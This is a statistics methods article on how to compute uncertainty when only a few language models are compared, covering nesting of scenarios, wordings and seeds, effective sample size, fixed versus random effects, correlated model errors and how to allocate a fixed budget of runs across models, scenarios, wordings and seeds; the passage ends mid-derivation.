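# Statistical inference when only a handful of language models are compared

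## How the data of a multi-model experiment are nested

In a multi-model experiment, researchers give the same situations to several language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare what the models do. They use such experiments to find out which models refuse harmful requests, which give in to a pushy user, or which tasks a model picks when it has a choice. These studies easily collect thousands of responses, but models are scarcer, and many studies cover between four and twenty. Statistical inference, the step from observed cases to a claim about unobserved ones, depends on how many independent pieces of evidence there are. Thousands of responses from a handful of models can provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than the number of responses suggests.

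Most of these experiments observe only the models' behaviour. The experimenter sends a model some text and codes the reply. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from 10 providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose, spending about $800 on model calls. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave a conversation and counted how often they used it. The typical outcome is a decline rate, the share of responses in which a model refuses or opts out of the offered task.

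### The levels

A model here means one version of a language model run with fixed settings. A scenario is one situation or task given to the models, which published benchmarks call an item or a question. Each scenario can have several wordings, and a seed is one of the repeated runs of the same model on the same wording. Repeated runs are useful because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can accept a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next.

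Most designs take one response from each seed, but a seed can yield several. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 models the same scripted scenes of four user messages each, so every run contains four replies. Replies from one run are hardly separate evidence because they share a conversation, and Parikh sensibly made one judgment for the whole run of whether the model held its position or gave in.

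Each response belongs to exactly one seed, each seed to one wording, and each wording to one scenario. Statisticians call this nesting. Seed 3 on one wording has no special connection with seed 3 on another. The data set that Ensign and colleagues built is nested in a similar way, with 163 categories of situation, 10 prompts per category and 10 samples per prompt, which makes 16,300 responses per model for each way of leaving.

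Models and scenarios, by contrast, are crossed, meaning that every model sees the same scenarios. Wang and colleagues put the same 900 pairs of questions to each of their models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has models from seven providers each score every call in the data. Crossing makes comparisons fair, since no model gets an easier set. Six models on 40 scenarios give 240 combinations of model and scenario, but there are still only 40 scenarios. An unusually off-putting scenario may push up the decline rates of all six models, and adding a seventh model would not dilute that effect.

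Models may also come in families. Parikh found that how a model kept its position or gave in (by naming the user's feelings, say, or citing its own rules) often varied with the company that built it. Two models from one developer may share training data or a common base model, in which case their results are not independent.

Results vary at every one of these levels. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 configurations. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Differences between models can be much larger. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), refusal rates for harmless requests on one task range from 0% to 87% depending on the model.

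### A constructed example

In a hypothetical experiment, six models from four developers respond to the same 40 scenarios. Each scenario has 3 wordings, and each wording is run with 5 seeds under each of two conditions, such as two versions of the instructions that precede the task. Each model therefore gives 40 × 3 × 5 = 600 responses per condition, for a total of 7,200 across all models and conditions. Models A1 and A2 come from one developer, and B1 and B2 from another.

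| Model (constructed data) | Decline rate, first condition | Decline rate, second condition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 29% | +9 |
| A2 | 18% | 30% | +12 |
| B1 | 31% | 35% | +4 |
| B2 | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| C | 24% | 30% | +6 |
| D | 22% | 20% | −2 |
| Mean | 25% | 30% | +5 |

Each model's own change has a standard error of 3 points, which comes from variation among the scenarios.

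### Basic terms

The mean is the ordinary average. The six decline rates in the first condition add up to 150, so their mean is 25%. Variance measures how far values spread around their mean. The six rates differ from 25 by −5, −7, +6, +10, −1 and −3 points. The squares of these differences sum to 220, and dividing by five, one less than the number of values, gives a variance of 44. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 6.6 points, and is in the same units as the original rates.

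A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would have across many repeats of the whole study with fresh draws. For the mean of n independent values, it equals their standard deviation divided by √n. In the example, each model's change is an average over 40 scenarios. If the changes in single scenarios have a standard deviation of 19 points, the standard error of their average is 19/√40, or about 3 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many scenarios.

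A 95% confidence interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way should contain the true value 95% of the time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a fictional model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the interval runs from 64.1% to 66.9%.

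The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Take a model that truly declines half the time. In 100 independent responses, a count of declines at least ten away from 50, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.06. Someone who observes 60 declines therefore just misses the customary threshold of 0.05 for "statistical significance". (The p-value is not the probability that there is no effect, though people often read it that way.)

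Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach that threshold when there is a real effect of a given size. With a standard error of 3 points and a true change of 6 points, power is about 52%. The true change would have to be about 8.4 points for power to reach the usual target of 80%.

Interval, p-value and power all lean on the standard error, and dividing by √n is correct only if the n values are independent.

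### What repeated observations are worth

Suppose that n observations each have variance σ² and that every pair of them has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each is a copy of the others. The variance of their sum consists of n variances σ² and n(n − 1) covariances ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which correlation inflates the variance of the mean. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would yield the same precision:

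n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

In the second form, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the denominator approaches ρ but never falls below it. Repeated observations with correlation ρ are therefore equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, however many the experimenter collects.

| Correlation ρ | n = 5 | n = 15 | n = 600 | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.63 | 11.72 | 46.22 | 50 |
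| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.95 | 4.97 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The correlation of 0.02 in the top row has almost no effect with five observations, but it reduces 600 observations to the equivalent of 46 independent ones.

Applied to the constructed example, the formula works scenario by scenario. A model gives 15 responses to each scenario in each condition. If their correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, and 600 responses would be worth 75. For a decline rate of 25%, the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to 5. (The change between conditions can still have a standard error as low as 3, because the same scenarios appear in both conditions and much of what is peculiar to a scenario cancels out.)

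A correlation of 0.5 is at the low end of what one study measured. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models ten times per item whether a given answer matched a reference answer. On the half of their material with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation among repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even at the lowest correlation, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

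Those values may not carry over, because grading answers is a different job from accepting or declining a task. Parikh's data are more relevant. Two runs of the same model on the same scene agreed on whether the model held or folded 90% of the time in the first set of scenes and 92% in the second. Raw agreement overstates how consistent the models were, because they folded in only 22% and 34% of runs, so two unrelated runs would often agree by chance. After correcting for chance, the agreement corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.8. At those correlations, two runs provide as much information as about 1.2 independent observations at most.

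Different wordings of a scenario also give overlapping information, though the overlap appears to be smaller. MGSM, a benchmark that Miller analyses, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, while accounting for the grouping by problem gives 1.62. The variance is therefore about 3.5 times larger, which implies a correlation near 0.28 between versions of the same problem and an effective sample size of about 700. Paraphrasing changes a question less than translating it does, so paraphrases of a scenario may well correlate more strongly.

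The correlation ρ depends on what two responses have in common. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to different answers to the same question. The first part's share of the total is the correlation between two answers to the same question. The same reasoning applies to responses that share a model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times per model, for 12,000 outputs on a single task. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and repeated runs for the remaining 11%.

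Two runs of one model on one prompt share everything except that last 11% of the variance, so their correlation is 0.89. A hundred such runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent observations, meaning outputs from new models on new prompts. Two outputs from one model on different prompts share only the model, so their correlation is 0.41, and however much output that model produces, it is equivalent to at most 2.4 independent observations. The shares are quite different for the number of ideas per response, where the model accounts for 51%, the prompt for 4% and repeated runs for 34%, so ρ can differ between measures in the same study.

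These ceilings apply to claims that generalize beyond what the observations share. To estimate only one model's decline rate on one exact wording, a researcher can treat separate runs as independent draws and count each in full. Using the resulting standard error for a broader claim understates the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied pipelines in which one model grades or labels text, and found that in two applications the naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones. In Messing's simulations, collecting more items made the naive intervals miss the true value more often, because they narrowed while the error from the choice of prompt and grading model stayed the same.

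*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences in a laboratory. The person provides 40 measurements but is only one participant. The paper uses an older term, pseudoreplication, for analysing single responses as though each came from a separate participant.

In the constructed example, the decline rate rose by 5 points on average. This figure is based on 7,200 responses from six models, four of which have a sibling model in the study, and all six were given the same 40 scenarios. If someone concludes from this figure that the second condition makes language models decline more often, is the sample size 7,200, 40 or six?

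## Decide what the models stand for

Each of the three numbers is the right sample size for some claim. The sentence "the second condition makes language models decline more often" can mean that these six models decline more often, that models of this kind generally do, or that models released next year will. The estimate is a 5-point rise in all three cases, but its likely error grows as the claim gets broader.

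### Three claims and their targets

Let D_ms be the change in model m's true decline rate on scenario s when the second condition replaces the first. It splits into four parts:

D_ms = μ + a_m + b_s + c_ms

Here μ is the average change over all the models and scenarios that the claim covers, a_m is model m's average change minus μ, and b_s is the amount by which scenario s raises or lowers the change for every model. The remainder, c_ms, is specific to model m on scenario s. V_model, V_scen and V_rest are the variances of these three terms, M is the number of models, and S is the number of scenarios. When estimated, V_rest also includes the chance variation between wordings and runs.

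A claim about the named models has this target:

θ_named = (1/M) × Σ (μ + a_m), summed over the M models

The models are fixed effects here because the study is about these particular models. If A2 reacts strongly to the second condition, that reaction is part of the effect being estimated, and a repeat of the study would use the same A2. Only the scenarios, wordings and runs would be new, so the variance of the estimate is V_scen/S + V_rest/(M × S).

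For a claim about a population of models, the target is θ_pop = μ. A repeat of the study would draw six other models with different values of a_m, which adds V_model/M to the error variance. The models are random effects here, each one a draw from the population.

For an unreleased model, the target is θ_new = μ + Δ + a_new, where Δ is the average change in future models minus the average change in today's. The new model's own departure, a_new, counts in full because it isn't averaged with those of other models. Even if Δ were zero, the variance would be V_model + V_model/M + V_scen/S + V_rest/(M × S). Data on current models contain no information about Δ, and developers may retrain a model because someone has published an awkward finding about it.

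In the constructed example, each model's own change has a standard error of 3 points, which is a variance of 9. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of this variance comes from scenarios that move all models alike. Then V_scen/S is 1.8 and V_rest/S is 7.2, so the variance for the six named models is 1.8 + 7.2/6 = 3.0. The six changes have a variance of 26.4 around their mean. Scenario noise accounts for 7.2 of that, which leaves about 19 for V_model. Treating the models as a sample adds a sixth of V_model, or 3.2, to the variance of 3.0.

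| Claim about the 5-point rise (constructed data) | What counts as error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These six models on these 120 wordings | Runs | 1.1 at most |
| These six models on scenarios of this kind | Runs, wordings, scenarios | 1.7 |
| Models of this kind on these 40 scenarios | Runs, models | 2.1 |
| Models of this kind on scenarios of this kind | Runs, wordings, scenarios, models | 2.5 |
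| One further model of this kind | The same, plus that model's own departure | 5.0 |

The top row is what an analyst gets by pooling all 7,200 responses as though they were independent. The p-value is then about two in a million. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic, but it answers a very small question, namely whether the same six models would again decline more often on the same 120 wordings. At the other end, a standard error of 5 points around an estimate of 5 points means that the next model could easily show no rise at all. (Where the models count as a sample, an interval also needs a larger multiplier than 1.96, because six models give only a rough estimate of the spread.)

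Even "the average change across models" can refer to several quantities. The figure of 5 points weights each model equally. If 60% of all conversations took place with A1 and 8% with each of the others, the average change per conversation would be 7.1 points. An average can also conceal effects that run in opposite directions. *DEPART* (2026) studies how seven models perform across 54 languages, including the effect of a language's "fertility", the number of pieces into which a model's tokenizer cuts its words. The effect is positive for some models and negative for others, so the average over the seven is close to zero although fertility matters for individual models. In such a case μ is a poor target, even if the estimate is precise.

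### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language ran into the same problem, which Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, following up a point that Coleman had made in 1964. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, averages each person's times for each word type, compares the averages across people, and finds that people read the nouns faster. New readers would probably also read these 20 nouns faster, but another 20 nouns might be harder, so the result does not yet support a claim about nouns in general. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that a language has too many possible words and sentences to list, so the materials of an experiment are nearly always a sample.

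Clark's remedy uses two tests. The F statistic in each divides the variation due to the effect by the variation that counts as error. F1 averages over the words and treats people as the source of error, while F2 averages over people and treats the words as the source of error. Clark then combined them:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

When the effect is a single difference, F is the squared ratio of the difference to its standard error, and the min F′ formula amounts to adding the two squared standard errors. In the constructed example, these are 4.4 with models as the source of error and 3.0 with scenarios. They sum to 7.4, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. This is slightly larger than the 2.5 in the table for the same claim because both squared standard errors include V_rest, so min F′ counts it twice.

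In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments to see how often each test gives a false positive. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. At a 5% threshold, that is at least half of all studies without a real effect. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little from one another or when people differ little in how they respond to the treatment.

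Some researchers disputed that treating stimuli as a fixed effect is always an error. In seminar slides, Schuurman (2011) summarizes a 1999 reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters often match the words in the two conditions on features such as length and frequency, or use the same words in both. Clark's argument assumes independent random draws, and careful matching removes much of the bias it predicts. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* likewise says that the problem can be ignored in some situations and that the right approach is debatable in others.

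The reply is partly right for experiments on language models. In the constructed example, matching is complete because every scenario appears in both conditions. But matching does not reduce b_s, the tendency of the second condition to have a stronger effect in some scenarios than in others.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's term, the fixed-effect fallacy, to language-model benchmarks, where the materials are again test questions. The same mistake is possible with the models themselves. Haase and colleagues, who had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, cite the fallacy as a reason not to judge a prompt by a single run. Their own test of whether the prompts differ in originality gives F = 4,001, with nearly 12,000 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind the error estimate). The test counts only the variation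 between repeated runs as error, so it supports a claim about their 12 models.

To claim that the prompts would also differ in other models, an analyst has to treat the variation in prompt effects between models as error. The published figures allow an approximate calculation. The interaction between model and prompt has F = 121 with the same denominator, so dividing 4,001 by 121 gives F = 33 with 99 degrees of freedom. For the number of ideas, the same division reduces F from 166 to 4.3. Both results are still well beyond what chance would produce, so the conclusion holds in this case. But the evidence for it is far weaker than the published F values suggest, and a smaller effect might not have been distinguishable from chance.

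Calling the models "random" in the analysis does not guarantee the wider claim. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) first treats its six models as fixed and then, as a check, as a sample from a broader population. The check acknowledges that six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variation between them. It finds that conversation memory multiplies the odds of one kind of error by 0.17, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.23. But the random part of this analysis is an intercept, which lets each model have its own baseline error rate. It assumes that memory has the same effect in every model. In the notation above, the analysis leaves out a_m, so the interval contains no allowance for models that respond differently. To generalize the effect to other models, the analysis would need a random slope, a separate memory effect for each model. (How to fit one with so few models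 is a problem of its own.)

Researchers also use random effects for reasons unrelated to sampling. *DEPART* uses them because seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages yield hundreds of combinations, and estimating each as a fixed quantity would give unstable results. Random effects pull estimates based on little data towards zero. This use is sensible and does not imply that the seven models were sampled from a population.

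### Models or scenarios as the unit

Methodologists give two seemingly conflicting pieces of advice about studies like the constructed one. The first is to treat the model as the experimental unit. Lin defines an experimental unit as the smallest entity that the researcher independently samples or manipulates, and takes the model to be that entity when a study compares several models. On this view, an analyst who pools the responses commits pseudoreplication. A later review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), explains that this is because all runs of one model share the same network and training history.

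The other piece of advice is to treat the scenarios as the sample. When every model answers the same scenarios, an analyst can use the difference between two models, or between two conditions, on each scenario as the data. Lin also recommends this when there are very few models, provided the conclusion is limited to the models tested. Lin advises treating results about models as essentially descriptive when there are fewer than five independent models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models in a benchmark of cultural values and uses the vignette, its term for a scenario, as the unit of analysis.

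Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, offer a way to decide between the two. They argue that clustering is "in essence a design problem" and that resemblance between observations from the same state or school, a common reason among economists for adjusting standard errors, is the wrong criterion. Clustering can enter through sampling, when researchers first draw some clusters from a population and then draw units within them, or through assignment, when units in the same cluster tend to get the same treatment.

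In the constructed experiment, assignment gives no reason to cluster by model, because every model gets both conditions on every scenario. This changes if the comparison concerns a property of the models, such as whether the developer publishes the weights, because all responses from one model then have the same value of that property. If three of the six models have published weights, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three. Even when the three models with published weights have the three highest decline rates, a two-sided test that compares the actual division with all 20 gives a p-value of 2/20 = 0.1, and adding scenarios cannot lower it. For claims of this type, the model is the unit of analysis, and the charge of pseudoreplication is correct without qualification.

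Whether the six models count as a sample depends on the claim. If the conclusion covers only these six, they are not a sample, and the advice to base the analysis on scenarios holds. If it covers models in general, they are at best a sample, and an analysis based on scenarios alone leaves out V_model. Leaving it out would not affect the standard error if all models reacted identically, because V_model would then be zero, but that is hard to believe when the changes range from −2 to +12 points.

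Didenko and colleagues write that ranking models requires treating the models as clusters, which seems too strict. They warn that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test can produce 8% to 12% false positives. This is a good reason for caution when drawing conclusions about models in general. But a ranking compares particular models, so by the argument of Abadie and colleagues, there is no sampling of models to account for. In practice, Didenko and colleagues use vignettes as the unit, which seems better justified than their explanation of it.

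The scenario position also has a weakness. Lin wants the items to come from a defined population of possible questions, but in most studies the researchers write the scenarios themselves or generate them with a language model, so there is no list to draw them from at random. "Scenarios of this kind" is then about as vague as "models of this kind". In practice, though, a researcher can check whether the result holds on another 40 scenarios, perhaps written by a different author following a stated procedure, but can't commission another six developers.

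### When the handful is the whole frontier

Someone may object that the six models are not a sample at all. If only a few companies train leading models and the study includes the current flagship of each, it has covered the whole population, and a census has no sampling error. The arithmetic supports this. When M models come from a finite population of N, the between-model part of the variance shrinks to

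(V_model/M) × (1 − M/N)

When the six models come from a population of eight, a quarter of the between-model variance term remains. The term vanishes when the six models are the whole population, and the standard error in the constructed example returns to 1.7 points.

The objection fails once people apply the conclusion to later releases, which they usually do. Readers seldom treat a paper on how "language models" behave as a historical note about six products. Even a model that keeps the same name can change. Lin cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial shifts on several benchmark tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, so a complete census of frontier models that March would have been out of date for at least one of them by summer.

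A researcher can still treat the six models as a sample by imagining them as draws from all the models that today's developers could have produced with slightly different data, staff and training decisions. A random effect then has a meaning even in a census, and V_model describes how much the next release might differ. This approach assumes that the process stays the same, so that Δ is zero. A researcher can state this assumption openly for readers to judge, but collecting more responses does not make it more credible.

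Most studies are far from a census. Researchers pick models they can reach through a commercial interface, can afford and expect readers to recognize. This is convenience sampling, and the standard errors in the table above don't account for any bias it introduces. For instance, models that are cheap to use may be smaller versions that refuse more or less often than the flagships. Researchers could in principle choose models at random. One public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists more than 2,000 of them. Six drawn at random from it would be a proper sample, but perhaps of little interest to someone who wants to know about the assistants most people use.

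The advice to treat each model as a participant in a psychology experiment therefore has limits. Lin concludes in the review that language models have an ambiguous status, since they are neither individual participants nor populations of independently varying individuals. Researchers can at least state which models they would have been willing to include, why they ended up with these, and whether their conclusion is meant to hold after these models are replaced.

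### Shared ancestry and correlated errors

The variance V_model/M assumes that the models are independent draws. Models that share a developer, a base model or training data may not be. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs.

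When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 13% and 33%. On the résumé task, Kim and colleagues found that the models' deviations from human ratings were also highly correlated.

They then estimated what raises the agreement of a pair, holding other features constant.

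| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | No data | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The bottom row adds up three of the published coefficients. On Helm, being accurate did about six times as much for agreement as coming from the same company, so choosing six strong models from six developers will not make their errors independent. Lineage can also be invisible. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. (Some caution about the coefficients is in order. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them. If the regression treats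 the pairs as independent, its standard errors are too small for the very reason under discussion here.)

Two smaller studies give more dramatic figures, and both need careful reading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise". By the formula for effective sample size, three observations with that correlation are worth only 1.2 independent ones.

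But the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which alone makes their errors correlate. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, so that the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and two forecasters guess at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and no connection to the truth or to each other. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80. The forecasts in the study were better than random guesses, so this calculation does not apply to them directly, but an unknown part of the 0.77 comes from the shared outcome rather than from shared training or shared bias. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors reportedly correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, is fair only if the human figures were calculated in the same way.

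*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) reports votes by five models on whether each of 63,529 software packages involves cryptography. If the votes were independent, each with an 8.2% chance of being a yes, the number of yes votes per package would have a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17. The ratio of the two variances, the design effect, is about 3.1, so the five votes carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The implied correlation between votes is 0.52. At that correlation, Hirsch and colleagues put the ceiling at about 2 independent votes, however many models are added.

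Here too, the votes are correlated partly because some packages really do involve cryptography and competent models correctly identify them. Five perfect classifiers would agree on every package and have an effective number of exactly one, without sharing any errors. The figure of 1.6 measures how much the votes overlap, and it is only a loose upper bound on how much of that overlap could come from shared mistakes.

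### Correlated answers and correlated effects

An experiment with two conditions measures how each model's answers change between them, and models that give similar answers need not change in similar ways. Suppose that, in the first condition, two models both decline four scenarios at rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The second condition raises these rates by 2, 8, 4 and 6 percentage points for one model and by 6, 6, 4 and 4 points for the other, an average of 5 points for each. The models' decline rates in the second condition still have a correlation above 0.99, but the correlation between their changes is zero. Whatever makes both models more likely to decline a scenario is present in both conditions, so it drops out of the difference. Conversely, two models may differ completely in which scenarios they decline, while the same added instruction raises both models' decline rates by the same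 amount in every scenario.

The three studies of correlated errors don't compare conditions, so they can't show how strongly treatment effects correlate between models. The data of Haase and colleagues allow an estimate. For originality, the prompt accounts for 36% of the variance and its interaction with the model for 12%, so the prompt effects of two of their models have an expected correlation of 36/(36 + 12), or 0.75. For the number of ideas, the shares are about 4% and 11%, and the correlation is only 0.28. Both results come from the same 12 models and the same prompts, so the correlation depends on the outcome measure even within one study.

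The claim also determines which correlations between models cause error. If all current models react alike to the second condition because they learned from much the same internet text, that common reaction is part of μ and causes no error in a claim about current models. If the claim extends to later models, which may lack this common source, the reaction is part of Δ and does cause error. Within the current population, error comes from models in the study that resemble each other more than two randomly chosen members of that population would. For answers on Hugging Face, this excess is 0.066 for a common developer and 0.076 for a common architecture, on top of the high agreement that nearly all pairs have.

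In the constructed example, siblings rise by similar amounts, with A1 and A2 gaining 9 and 12 points and B1 and B2 gaining 4 and 1. Two pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, but we can calculate how much a given correlation would reduce the effective sample size. If the values of a_m have a correlation of ρ within each pair and none across developers, six models are equivalent to 36/(6 + 4ρ) independent ones. That is 4.5 models at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.6 if siblings respond identically. The worst case is below four, the number of developers, because the simple average gives A and B twice the weight of C and D. Averaging the models within each developer first gives the developers equal weight and raises the effective sample size in that case to four.

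## Allocate runs across models, scenarios, wordings and seeds

The constructed experiment uses 7,200 responses. A researcher could collect the same number from twice as many models and half as many scenarios, or from 600 scenarios with one run each. The standard error of the average change can differ by a factor of almost two between these plans. To choose well among them, the researcher needs to know how much error each level contributes.

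### The variance as a sum

For a claim about models and scenarios of this kind, the variance of the average change is V_model/M + V_scen/S + V_rest/(M × S). The last term lumps together everything specific to one model on one scenario. Suppose each scenario has W wordings and each wording has K seeds. Then V_rest has three parts:

V_rest = V_int + V_word/W + V_seed/(W × K)

V_int, the interaction, is the variance in how particular models react to particular scenarios. V_word is the variance between wordings of a scenario, and V_seed is the variance between runs of one wording. Putting this into the formula gives

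Var(mean change) = V_model/M + V_scen/S + V_int/(M × S) + V_word/(M × S × W) + V_seed/(M × S × W × K)

Each denominator counts the independent draws at that level. The average contains M × S × W × K independent draws of seed noise, but only M values of a_m and S values of b_s. Since b_s is the same for every model, averaging over six models does not reduce it.

Extra seeds therefore reduce only the last term. Extra wordings reduce the last two, extra scenarios reduce everything except V_model/M, and extra models reduce everything except V_scen/S. (A wording may also move all models alike. The variance of that part has the denominator S × W, so extra models don't reduce it either.)

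### Doubling each level in the example

Each model's change has an error variance of 9 squared points. The variance of 26.4 among the six changes includes both this error and real differences between the models. The earlier calculation assumed that a fifth of the error came from scenarios that move all models alike. If none of it does, the six errors are independent, and 26.4 − 9 = 17.4 squared points remain for V_model. The standard error of the mean change is then √(26.4/6) = 2.10 points.

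Suppose 6 of the 9 squared points come from scenarios, 1 from wordings and 2 from seeds. Seeds contribute 2 if runs on the same wording have a correlation of 0.7, the lower of the two values implied by Parikh's repeated runs. The split of the other 7 between scenarios and wordings is an assumption.

| What increases (constructed data) | Standard error when doubled | Standard error without limit |
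|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Wordings | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| Scenarios | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Models | 1.48 | 0 |

Each doubling requires another 7,200 responses. Doubling the seeds reduces the standard error by 0.04 points, while doubling the models reduces it by 0.62. Even with unlimited scenarios, the standard error stays at √(17.4/6) = 1.70, because six models are only six draws from the population. The gain from doubling the models assumes that the new models are as independent as the old ones, which would not be true of six more sibling models. The value 17.4 is also a rough estimate when it comes from six models.

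### Scenarios that move every model

Now suppose that 4 of the 9 squared points come from scenario effects common to all models. A scenario that raises all six changes by the same amount leaves the spread between them as it was, so the 26.4 contains none of this error. For a claim about new scenarios it comes on top, undivided:

√(26.4/6 + 4) = 2.90

V_model is then 26.4 − 5 = 21.4, since only 5 squared points of error are specific to each model. Doubling the number of models lowers the standard error to 2.49, and adding more models can never bring it below 2. Doubling the number of scenarios instead lowers it slightly further, to 2.45.

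An analyst can't determine which case applies from the six changes alone, but can check whether the models' changes on single scenarios are correlated. An effect common to all models makes any two models' changes correlate across scenarios. Here the scenario-level variance is 9 × 40 = 360, of which 4 × 40 = 160 is common, so the correlation would be 160/360, or 0.44.

Giving every model its own 40 scenarios would avoid common scenario error and give a standard error of 2.25, but it takes 240 scenarios. Running all six models on all 240, an average of 2.5 times per scenario, takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 2.17. It also keeps comparisons between models fair, because the common difficulty of the items cancels out of the difference between two models that answer the same items, as *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) derives.

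### Designs of equal cost

The following designs all use 7,200 responses, with the components from the example.

| Models × scenarios × wordings × seeds (constructed data) | Standard error, no common scenario effects | Standard error, 4 of the 9 common |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 40 × 1 × 15 | 2.18 | 2.96 |
| 6 × 40 × 3 × 5 (as run) | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| 6 × 120 × 1 × 5 | 1.93 | 2.35 |
| 6 × 600 × 1 × 1 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
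| 12 × 20 × 3 × 5 | 1.72 | 3.26 |
| 12 × 300 × 1 × 1 | 1.37 | 1.64 |

Seed noise contributes the same amount in every row because the total number of runs never changes. Moving runs from repeats to new scenarios lowers the other terms without adding seed noise. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* proves the simplest case, that a model's average score over a fixed number of evaluations has the smallest variance when no item repeats. Adding models by cutting scenarios is riskier, because the design with 12 models and 20 scenarios is second best if scenarios have no common effects and worst if they do.

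This advice changes when the claim covers only a fixed set of scenarios. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models as graders, gives the variance when a researcher draws S items at random from a benchmark of N. As with a finite population of models, the part due to differences between items is multiplied by (1 − S/N), so it vanishes when the researcher uses every item. After that, only repeats can reduce the variance. Messing tested this with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on estimated variance components, which added new questions first and varied the prompt once the questions ran out. At large budgets, that plan had about half the error of one that asked each question only once and so could not use the rest of its budget.

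Scenarios also cost something to write. Let c be the cost of writing and checking one scenario, in units of one round of runs (every model once in each condition). Let A be the variance that scenario terms add to the mean per scenario, V_scen + V_int/M, and let B be the variance that a single run adds, (V_word + V_seed)/M, if every run has its own wording. With K runs per scenario, a budget pays for a number of scenarios proportional to 1/(c + K). The variance is then proportional to (A + B/K) × (c + K), which is smallest at

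K = √(c × B/A)

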